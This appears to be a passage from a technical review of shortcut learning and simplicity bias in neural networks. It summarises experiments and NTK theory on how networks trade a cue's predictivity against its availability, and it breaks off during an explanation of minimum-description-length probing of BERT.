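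In a small artificial example, they traced the benefit to two changes the method makes to the learning signal. It gives more weight to training examples that the easy cue already classifies well but the hard cue doesn't, and it increases the size of the steps that improve the hard cue. Imposing these two effects directly gave the same improvement as the method. Flatness and the use of an easy cue can therefore vary separately, although the experiments did not check which cue the networks' answers followed when the two cues disagreed.

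The counting method that Pakman and colleagues used could test the abundance explanation directly. Researchers would apply it to a small network and a diagonal training set, measuring the unbiased accuracy for each cue instead of test accuracy. This would show what share of the weight settings that fit the diagonal follow colour, which they could compare with the share of trained networks that do. If colour solutions were a minority and training still nearly always found them, abundance could not be the cause.

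## A very simple cue placed beside a complex one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) starts from a definition of simplicity and builds data to fit it, whereas Scimeca and colleagues chose their cues first and estimated the complexity of each afterwards. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a cue that predicts the label perfectly. A cue is simpler if a classifier needs fewer cuts along the number line to separate the labels. A linear cue is positive for label A and negative for label B, so it needs one cut, at zero. In a k-slab cue, the labels alternate across k bands, so it needs k − 1 cuts.

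| Cue | Labels along the number line | Cuts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | B A | 1 |
| 3-slab | A B A | 2 |
| 5-slab | A B A B A | 4 |
| 7-slab | A B A B A B A | 6 |

To measure how much a network relies on a cue, the researchers scramble it, replacing its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. The cue keeps its usual range but no longer carries information about the label. If performance falls to chance, the network depended on that cue, and if performance doesn't change, it wasn't using it.

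The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on a dataset that combined one linear cue with 49 five-slab cues. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well a network's output separates the two labels (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Scrambling the linear cue reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while scrambling all 49 slab cues together left it at 1.00. The networks were able to learn the slab cues, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear cue was missing. Even with 249 slab cues and one linear cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one.

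Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, in which the linear cue is +1 for A and −1 for B, and a 3-slab cue is 0 for B and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for A. The other numbers are noise. After training, the weights on the linear cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab cue, where d is the length of the list.

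This happens because, in the first training steps, the signal that changes a unit's weight on a cue is roughly the average of label times cue value, with the labels written as +1 and −1. For the linear cue, this product is always 1. For the slab cue, it is 0 for class B, and its +1s and −1s cancel for class A, so the average is about 0. The proof uses a loss that gives no signal for an example once the network classifies it by a safe margin, so the network can fit the data with the linear cue before the slab cue's weights have moved much. Hermann and Lampinen's networks faced the same obstacle with XOR.

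### A digit above a photograph

Shah and colleagues also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. They trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 such images, then scrambled each half in turn. The table gives the AUC.

| Network | Intact images | Photograph scrambled | Digit scrambled |
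|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The results were similar with two other pairings of digits and photographs, where the AUC with scrambled digits ranged from 0.50 to 0.54. Scrambling would lower the accuracy of a network that reads only the digit from 100% to 50%, because a random digit still matches the label half the time. The researchers describe the networks as completely invariant to the photograph. The AUCs slightly above 0.5 suggest that some networks may have learned something from the photograph, but far too little to help.

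Both halves match the label in every image, but for a network like GoogLeNet the digit is more dependable as well as simpler. GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits. The slab data don't have this problem, because networks could learn either kind of cue perfectly.

In another slab dataset, the simple cue was less reliable than the complex ones. The linear cue was ambiguous for 10% of examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 7-slab cues was perfectly predictive. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six fully connected networks. The best versions still scored only 94% to 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear cue was scrambled. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, more than the linear cue allows, so they must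 have memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slab cues.

The preference for the linear cue persisted even when a network had learned more complex cues first. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified by 7-slab cues, added a linear cue to the data and continued training. The network came to use the linear cue as well. When they started instead from an equal average of that network's weights and random weights, the trained network used only the linear cue. But when all 50 cues were 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights relied on different cues.

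### One pixel in 50,176

The digit fills half of the picture, but Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used a single pixel as the added cue. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and recoloured one pixel. Its position and colour varied from image to image around values typical of the class. In two other versions, they added noise to the whole image. One turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with a different percentage for each class. The other shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount whose average depended on the class.

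They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on images with the correct class's cue, another class's cue, or no added cue. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the correct cue. With the wrong pixel or the wrong black-and-white noise, it fell to chance or below, which means that the networks often gave the added cue's label. Without an added cue, accuracy was close to chance, although ResNet-101 stayed somewhat more accurate in the pixel experiment. Standard methods of reducing overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not change this pattern.

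As with the digits, the added cue was probably the more reliable one for these networks. An earlier version of the work, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), added the pixel to only three of the ten classes. VGG-16 classified the seven unaltered classes with nearly 90% accuracy and the three with the pixel almost perfectly. When the pixel was removed, accuracy on those three classes dropped below chance, so the network hadn't carried over its use of shape from the other seven.

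Malhotra and Bowers also trained a network to classify the ordinary photographs, then continued training it on images that contained the pixel. Afterwards, giving images another class's pixel reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%. Removing the pixel left accuracy close to chance, although the network could classify photographs without the pixel before the second stage. The researchers connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The pixel was enough to label every image in the second stage, so nothing rewarded the network for retaining what it had learned about shape.

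A change to the architecture helped more than this earlier training. In the 2020 paper, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular width and orientation and resemble cells in the part of the brain where visual processing begins. Because training could not alter these filters, the network couldn't develop its own detectors for isolated pixels. It relied much less on the pixel and the noise, but performed worse overall. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will continue to favour texture, however much data they get, unless their architecture changes. The Gabor result partly supports this, since a built-in constraint changed which cue the network used. But the filters make only one kind of shortcut harder to detect, and they would do little against a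 shortcut made of edges.

### People and networks learn the same new categories

The pixel experiments don't show what people would do with a cue they could see clearly. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks the same five made-up categories. Each image consisted of small coloured patches arranged in five bars, and each category had its own arrangement of bars, which the researchers call its shape. A second cue also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

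Each experiment had 25 participants. They saw 300 training images for one second each and learned after every answer whether it was right. The test images showed both cues together, the shape of one category with the second cue of another, the shape alone, or the second cue alone. The researchers gave the same task to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and averaged its results over ten random seeds. They also calculated the answers of an ideal learner that used all the information in the training images and had no prior preference. It learned both cues in every experiment.

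In the first three experiments, people relied on shape. They did well whenever the shape was present, even if the second cue contradicted it, but scored between 20% and 24% with the second cue alone, where chance was 20%. When the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, the average suggested that people used both cues, but the individual results showed that 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour.

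By contrast, ResNet-50 relied more on the second cue than on shape. It did well with the second cue alone in all four experiments, and worse with shape alone. When the cues conflicted, it chose the category indicated by shape no more often than chance. It still learned something about shape, since its accuracy with shape alone was above chance except when the whole figure was coloured.

The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training images, so only the second cue appeared in all of them. People kept using shape in the first three experiments, but in the fourth the number who relied on it fell from 12 to 7. The network used the second cue almost exclusively.

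Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 pretrained for shape on the stylized photographs of Geirhos and colleagues. While the cues were equally predictive, it recognised the new categories by shape more often than the ordinary version did. Once the second cue became more predictive, it followed that cue instead, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. The frozen layers must still have passed on enough information about the second cue for a single layer to use it, so a shape bias on photographs doesn't mean that a network has discarded the other cues.

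Competition from shape only partly explains why people missed the second cue. In a further experiment with ten people per group, the bars had no consistent arrangement, so only the second cue could identify the category.

| Only cue available | People's accuracy | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of whole figure | 98.7% | High |
| Average patch size | 52.4% | High |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% | High |
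| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% | High |

People stayed at chance on the last two cues even after the researchers told them what to look for, tripled the viewing time and raised the pay. In a pilot study, people could point to a patch's position with a typical error of a quarter of its width, so poor eyesight wasn't the problem. The researchers suggest that comparing several colours or positions across images strains working memory.

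The comparison is somewhat uneven because ResNet-50 trained on 2,000 images until its error stopped falling, while people saw a few hundred images once each. The ideal learner's performance shows that those few hundred images held enough information to learn both cues, but people might still have learned the second cue after several thousand. People also had a lifetime of experience of a world where shape usually identifies objects, which pretraining on photographs reproduces only in part.

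### Counting training epochs

Wolnitza and Dellen's *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) measures a cue's complexity by how much training a network needs to learn it. The images are 30 × 30 grids of black and white pixels, in three classes. The easier cue is a scatter of 27 pixels, spread evenly in one class, gathered in the centre in another and in a corner in the third. The harder cue is a set of three small symbols, also totalling 27 pixels, at random positions. The classes differ in how many of the three symbols are plus signs rather than crosses.

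Fully connected networks needed an average of 95 epochs to learn the scatter alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone. With both cues in every image, training took 46 epochs. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units then classified 96.2% of the images that contained only the scatter and 33.3%, chance level, of those that contained only the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen stopped training early to prevent overfitting, so the network had little time to learn the symbols. It might have learned them with longer training, because its accuracy with both cues was 97.5% and the symbols could have corrected the remaining errors.

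They then gave 23% of the images the scatter of a wrong class. The symbols still always matched the correct class, and a network that used them alone could reach about 99% or 100% accuracy.

| Training images, hidden layers (100 units each) | Scatter alone | Symbols alone | Images with 23% wrong scatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter always right, 1 layer | 96.2% | 33.3% | 75.6% |
| Scatter wrong in 23%, 1 layer | 77.4% | 85.0% | 87.1% |
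| Scatter wrong in 23%, 10 layers | 93.4% | 33.0% | 73.9% |

Wolnitza and Dellen conclude that a network switches to the harder cue when the easier one becomes unreliable. That holds for their networks with one to three hidden layers, although even these lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy by continuing to use the scatter. The ten-layer networks mostly kept using the scatter despite the errors it caused.

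The averages also suggest that a few of the deep networks did switch. With 500 units per layer, ten-layer networks scored 42.5% on symbols alone over five runs, with a standard error of 9.4 points. One run at 80% and four at chance would give almost exactly that mean and standard error.

### Who decides which cue is simple?

It is circular to call a cue simple, or available, only because networks use it. Shah and colleagues avoid this by defining simplicity with a count that depends only on the data, and its predictions could have failed. The 5-slab cues lost to a linear cue, but in another dataset a single 5-slab cue beat 49 7-slab cues just as completely. Whether networks used a 5-slab cue therefore depended on how simple the competing cues were, as the definition implies.

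No such count exists for the digits and photographs. Most people would agree that a 0 is easier to tell from a 1 than a car from a truck, but that is a judgement, not a measurement. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier work for lacking a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and so relying on partly artificial images in which features are easier to define.

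Counting the epochs needed to learn a cue works for any cue that a researcher can isolate. Wolnitza and Dellen measured each cue in networks that had only that cue to learn, so the count doesn't depend on which cue a network used when both were present. But it does depend on the type of network. A fully connected network has to learn to recognise a plus sign separately at each position, so a convolutional network might learn the symbols much sooner. The epoch counts also don't fully support the word "abstract" in the paper's title, since a cue can be slow to learn without being abstract.

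The pixel experiments test whether networks prefer shape. They don't rank the cues by simplicity, and their result doesn't depend on a theory of why the pixel wins. In the experiments with made-up categories, Malhotra and colleagues call the colour of a whole figure simple and the colour of one bar complex, but only after people had learned the first and failed to learn the second. The test without shape still provides an independent check, because the only cue other than shape that people learned almost perfectly by itself was also the only one that rivalled shape when both were available.

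We can infer little about ResNet-50 from that check, since the network learned all four second cues. A patch in a fixed position was easy for the network but impossible for people in the time allowed. Simplicity in this sense depends on the learner as well as the data, so ranking cues by human judgement may not predict which one a network will use.

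## Trading predictive strength against availability

If a digit and the photograph beside it both always match the label, a network can read the digit and ignore the photograph without losing accuracy. To measure how much predictivity a network will give up for an easier cue, researchers have to set predictivity and availability independently, which is hard to do with photographs. In their 2023 paper on shortcut learning, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which one number sets each cue's predictivity and others set its availability.

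### Data with separate controls

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two cue values. Cue 1 is the potential shortcut and cue 2 is the core cue, the one that predicts the label better or equally well. A program draws each value z from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre at yμ. The larger μ is, the less the curves for the two labels overlap. The best guess from one cue alone is its sign, so the cue's predictivity ρ is the chance that its sign matches the label:

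ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ.

| Predictivity ρ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre μ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.28 |

The two cues' errors are also correlated (0.6 in the main experiments), so when one cue is misleading, the other often is too.

The network doesn't receive z₁ and z₂ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

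x = a₁z₁u₁ + a₂z₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are random directions of length 1. The factor a is the cue's amplification. A large a corresponds to a cue that many inputs repeat or that varies over a wide range. Amplification changes how much of the list a cue accounts for but not how much information it carries, because the list contains no other noise and a classifier can undo the scaling by using a smaller weight.

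Nesting is the other way to change availability. The program passes a cue's part of the list through several layers of a fixed random network with S-shaped activation functions, and the trained network has to undo those layers to recover the cue. Nesting is a graded version of the earlier contrast between a single bit and XOR.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

The optimal classifier for these data uses a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂, with weights proportional to μ₁ − 0.6μ₂ and μ₂ − 0.6μ₁. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue has a predictivity of 0.90, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.66.

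To measure a network's reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested it on a 30 × 30 grid of cue values, half of which are conflict items. With answers written as +1 and −1, the score is

reliance = |average of answer × sign(z₁)| − |average of answer × sign(z₂)|

A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is a classifier's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

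If a classifier gives the shared answer whenever the cues agree, and follows the shortcut on a share f of the conflict items, the two averages are f and 1 − f, so its reliance is 2f − 1. Shortcut bias is then twice the difference between the network's f and the optimal classifier's. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of the grid's conflict items, those where the core cue is close to zero and the shortcut is not. One network plotted in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which means that its f was 26.5 percentage points higher than the optimal classifier's.

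The score is harder to interpret when the shortcut is weak. If the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78, its optimal weight is negative, because the two cues' errors are correlated and the weak cue is best used to cancel some of the noise in the strong one. The formula takes absolute values, so a negative weight still counts as reliance on the shortcut.

### What the networks gave up

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. The core cue always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. When the shortcut also had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on whichever cue was amplified more. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive.

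| What varied | Fixed settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | Shortcut predictivity 0.85, amplified 64 times as much as the core cue | Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias |
| Activation function | Both predictivities 0.9, shortcut amplified 32 times as much | ReLU and tanh networks had a larger bias than linear ones |
| Nesting of the core cue | Equal amplification | Networks preferred the less nested cue |

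The most useful comparison is with a linear network, which has hidden layers but no activation function. It can compute only weighted sums, and the weighted sum with the least squared error is the optimal rule whatever the amplification. A linear network trained for long enough should therefore end up close to that rule, and in the experiments the linear networks were relatively unbiased. ReLU networks with a single hidden layer showed a clear bias on the same data, so the bias depends on the network's nonlinearity as well as on the data.

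Ratios of 32 and 64 are large. The length of a cue copied into n inputs grows with the square root of n, so amplifying a cue by 64 is equivalent to copying it into 4,096 times as many inputs. The image experiments used more ordinary differences in availability.

### A large circle and a small square

Each image contains a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape depends on one cue value. Both cues are colours, and the researchers changed availability only by changing the size of the shapes. The square covered 400 of the 50,176 pixels, and the circle covered one to five times as many.

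ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew, although both cues had a predictivity of 0.9. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. This is cleaner evidence than most comparisons of colour with shape or texture with shape, because the bias can't be explained by one kind of cue being inherently easier to process.

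The result supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to the textured backgrounds in the 2018 images. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, who gradually faded the textured background and found that networks classified by shape more often.

### Birds and faces

The researchers then tested Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 got better at images where the cues agreed and much worse at those where they conflicted. An optimal classifier using both cues would hardly have changed. For example, if the background is correct 90% of the time and the two cues' errors are independent, the odds on a conflicting image favour the bird 11 to 1 (0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9). Photographs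 from CelebA gave a similar result, with the annotation "attractive" as the core cue and "smiling" as the other.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background and the smile must be more available, since predictivity can't explain the networks' behaviour. That inference has a gap, because the figure of 0.99 measures how well the annotated bird type matches the label, and a network trained on about 1,200 photographs may identify the bird type much less reliably than the background. Some of the background's apparent availability may therefore be a difference in how well the network can recognise each cue.

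Direct changes to the images are better evidence. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each type of change, and the networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged relative to the background, or when the background was blurred, converted to grey, partly removed or covered with either of two kinds of noise. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained, also responded to these changes, although pretraining generally helped it to use the bird. However, most of the changes also make the background harder to identify, so they reduce its usable information along with its availability, and only the experiments with artificial vectors fully separate the two.

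### More data and other optimisers

Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples in the vector experiments, and the trade-off between predictivity and availability probably depends on that number. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested this with parity cues, which generalise XOR. A parity cue consists of d bits, half of which matter, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter from 70 possibilities when d = 8 and 924 when d = 12, so longer cues are less available. Random errors in the labels set a cue's predictivity.

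One experiment paired an 8-bit cue that had a predictivity of 0.85 with a cue that had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a plain feed-forward network and a small transformer learned to use the more predictive cue in every case. A harder experiment combined five short cues, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one perfect cue. With 8,000 examples, both networks classified about 99.9% of the training data correctly but usually failed to use the perfect cue when it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the feed-forward network improved and the transformer often did worse. The two architectures are only loosely comparable because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and the networks used different learning rates and regularisation.

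These results fit the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a network switches to a more complex cue once it has enough data to justify the extra description length. Their account also implies that more data can eventually do harm. For example, a watermark that reveals an image's source may predict the training labels better than the digit's shape does, but it is also more complex. A network should therefore switch from a simpler cue to shape once it has enough data, and then from shape to the watermark when the dataset is larger still.

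The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, also affects which cue a network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers on handwritten digits with an added pixel that also predicts the label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the error signal directly, while Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the size of updates in different directions. SGD gave better accuracy on the digit when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. The paper's explanation is that SGD concentrates on the dominant cue, which helps while that cue is the digit, whereas Muon learns both cues at the same time. Amplifying a cue may therefore produce a smaller shortcut bias with one optimiser than with another.

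### Neural tangent kernels

To explain why nonlinear networks favour the amplified cue, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Suppose a network takes one small training step on a single example x′. The step changes all its weights slightly, so its output on another input x changes too. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how the output on x responds to each weight. If K is large, learning about x′ also teaches the network about x. In an ordinary network K changes during training, but as the hidden layers become infinitely wide it stays fixed. Mathematicians can then work out what the network will learn without training it.

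The kernel splits learning into separate patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, and the network learns each one at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the error in pattern i shrinks over time t as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is four times another's, then when the first pattern's error has fallen to 10% of its initial value, the second's is still at 56%.

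For a linear network with two layers, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of x and x′. To solve the equations, Hermann and colleagues assumed that the examples of each class lie very close to their centre, which is (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) for one class and (−a₁μ₁, −a₂μ₂) for the other. The only pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue is then an input's position along the line through the two centres.

They tested for bias by slightly rescaling one cue in the formula for the learned function and measuring the alignment between the old and new functions, which is 1 if they differ only in overall size. A network is unbiased by this test if the alignment is equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification. With only one pattern available, rescaling a cue can change the size of a linear network's function but not its form, so the alignment stays at 1 and the sensitivity to both cues is zero.

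In this calculation, an "unbiased" linear network can still give the cues unequal weight. Its function is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, so if two cues are equally predictive, one with twice the amplification counts four times as much. This happens because the calculation assumes almost no scatter, so the network has only two distinct training points and can fit them without reducing the weight on the larger cue. The linear networks in the experiments trained on widely scattered data and could learn to undo the amplification. Linear networks therefore count as unbiased for different reasons in the theorem and in the experiments.

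### The formula for ReLU networks

The ReLU kernel depends on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. Hermann and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic approximation and found two patterns with equal eigenvalues. One is linear, and the other takes the same value at x and −x. Rescaling a cue now changes the mixture of the two patterns, so the alignment can fall below 1.

The sensitivity ζ of each cue is a derivative of the alignment, that is, a rate of change as the cue's scale changes. The first eight derivatives are the same for both cues. The ninth differs:

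|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

Everything apart from the difference a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. The direction of the bias relative to availability is

sign of (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias towards the more amplified cue. If the cues are equally predictive, the two brackets always have the same sign, so the bias is towards the more amplified cue. Otherwise, the bias is towards the less predictive cue only if its greater amplification makes up for its smaller μ. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and a core cue with 0.90 have centres μ of 1.04 and 1.28. The bias is towards the shortcut when its amplification exceeds the core cue's by more than the ratio of the centres, a factor of about 1.24.

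| Amplification of the shortcut relative to the core cue | Cue that wins | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Core cue, which is also the more amplified | + |
| Between 1 and 1.24 | Core cue, although it is less amplified | − |
| Above 1.24 | Shortcut | + |

By the same formula, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.80 needs about 1.5 times the amplification of the core cue, and one with a predictivity of 0.60 needs about five times as much as the core cue.

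*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a related condition for the early stages of training. In this 2026 analysis, a network learns the spurious cue faster than the core one if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core cues, and α describes how often the spurious cue goes with the label. At α = 0.85, the spurious cue has to be about 1.43 times as strong. The two thresholds come from different models and shouldn't match exactly, but both let strength compensate for unreliability.

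### How far to trust the threshold

The figure of 1.24 is exact only for an infinitely wide two-layer network with an approximate kernel and examples that have almost no scatter. Hermann and colleagues checked the kernel approximation by simulating the exact ReLU kernel with 50 training examples, and the signs followed the same trend. But the standard deviation was 0.01 in that check and 1 in the vector experiments.

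The small scatter also makes it hard to interpret μ as predictivity. The table that converts μ to ρ assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the scatter is close to zero, both cues separate the classes perfectly, and μ acts as a second kind of amplification. The formula then describes two perfect cues of different sizes, so applying it to cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time is an extrapolation.

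Because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative, the formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. According to the paper's expressions, doubling the size of one of two equal cues lowers the alignment only from 1 to about 0.9999998. This calculation does not predict a shortcut bias as large as 0.53.

The calculation also labels the two classes 1 and 0. With labels of +1 and −1, the pattern that treats x and −x alike would cancel out, because the classes are mirror images of each other. Only the linear pattern would remain, and the same test would show no bias in the ReLU network either. Hermann and colleagues describe the bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their experiments support the link with nonlinearity better than the theorem does.

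### The majority cue in linear networks

Training data often contain a few conflict items. In a typical version of Waterbirds, 95% of water birds appear over water and 5% over land. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on such data without assuming small scatter. They treated the images as clusters, such as water birds over water and water birds over land. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples and has its centre at distance mₖ from the origin. V is the scatter (variance) of examples around their cluster's centre, averaged over all clusters.

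If the directions to the centres are perpendicular, the pattern that belongs to cluster k has the eigenvalue V + πₖmₖ², so the network learns the patterns of large clusters faster. Once training has converged under squared error, the size of the weight on that pattern is

wₖ = πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²)

As an example, take two large clusters with 45% of the data each and two small ones with 5% each, all at distance 1.

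| Average scatter V | Weight for a large cluster | Weight for a small cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The network favours the cue shared by the majority of examples even after it has finished training if the scatter is substantial, but this preference disappears when there is almost no scatter. Lim and colleagues found the same in a small ReLU network that classified four clusters in two dimensions. Its decision boundary shifted towards the larger clusters only when the scatter was large.

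This doesn't contradict the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two studies varied different things. Hermann and colleagues held a cue's predictivity constant and tested whether changing its scale changed the learned function. Lim and colleagues held the scale roughly constant and changed how many examples share the cue, which is closer to changing its predictivity. They also had no optimal classifier to subtract. Their weights are those of the best linear fit, so a network with those weights has no excess reliance relative to the best linear rule. A linear network can therefore be unaffected by a cue's scale and still favour the majority cue.

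Scale does have some effect in the second analysis. A more distant centre raises the eigenvalue, so the network learns the pattern sooner, but when mₖ is large the final weight falls roughly as 1/mₖ. The network compensates for a large cue with a smaller weight, as the linear networks in the vector experiments could. A pattern learned sooner may therefore not have more influence in the end. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation of using eigenvalues to predict what a trained network will do.

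They also examined a common explanation of shortcut learning, that training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps increasing the margin by which a network classifies its examples and so favours the easy cue. A related earlier idea, gradient starvation, is that once a network has learned one cue well enough to reduce the loss, it receives little signal to learn others. One proposed remedy is a penalty on large outputs. Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network a very strong penalty leads to the same relative weights as squared error. Those weights still favour the majority cue, so margins can't be the only cause.

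### Measuring availability in trained networks

Lim and colleagues also turned availability into a number that researchers can compute for real images. For any labelling g of the images, written as a list of +1s and −1s, they calculate

availability = gᵀKg / (|g|² |K|)

where K is the kernel of the actual network on 500 training images and |K| is its overall size. The result is high when the labelling matches the patterns that the network learns fastest. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the availability of the patch labels rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

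For a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels that the network seemed to have learned were more available than the true ones, but the gap was sometimes small. After 1,000 updates with cross-entropy, it averaged 0.015 on Waterbirds, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs, and 0.098 on coloured digits, with a spread of 0.013. For the photographs, the researchers based the shortcut labels on the network's own test predictions. On Waterbirds, for example, they counted an image as positive only if it showed a water bird over water, because the network classified most other images as land birds. The network's answers would therefore be expected to match these labels, but the labels' higher availability is a separate finding.

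Availability in this sense depends on the network's initial weights. In a dataset of dog and cat images where fur colour predicted the animal 95% of the time, the colour-based labels were more available to a randomly initialised ResNet-18, which came to depend on them. The true labels were more available to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, and this network relied on them more.

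The measure failed in one test. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds images with smaller birds. The network first learned to classify every image as a land bird, because most images showed land birds. As a result, the measure rated the background labels as less available than the true labels early in training, yet the trained network's predictions were closer to the background labels.

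## Language models fine-tuned when a surface cue and an intended cue both work

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict words in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of one task. Pretraining leaves the model biased towards some cues, so researchers can measure how easily it learns each cue and then check whether this predicts which one it uses.

The question arose from an error made by BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) notes that in 10% of the training pairs with this overlap, the first sentence did not imply the second, and that probes can read who did what to whom from BERT's activations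 with over 90% accuracy. BERT therefore used the less reliable cue although the better one was decodable. The paper proposes that the better cue was harder to extract.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure extractability as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, called the online code, they proceed as follows:

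1. They agree on a type of probe, its random seed, its training procedure and a division of the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits, or one bit if K = 2.
3. Both train the same probe on that block, so they end up with identical copies. Alice uses hers to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 bits at p = 0.93.
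4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits. In the invented example below, Alice sends 160 labels for each of two cues. The probe learns the easy cue after 20 examples but needs 80 for the hard one.

| Labels sent | Easy cue, bits per label | Easy cue, total bits | Hard cue, bits per label | Hard cue, total bits |
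|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 41–80 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 81–160 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| All | | 29 | | 68 |

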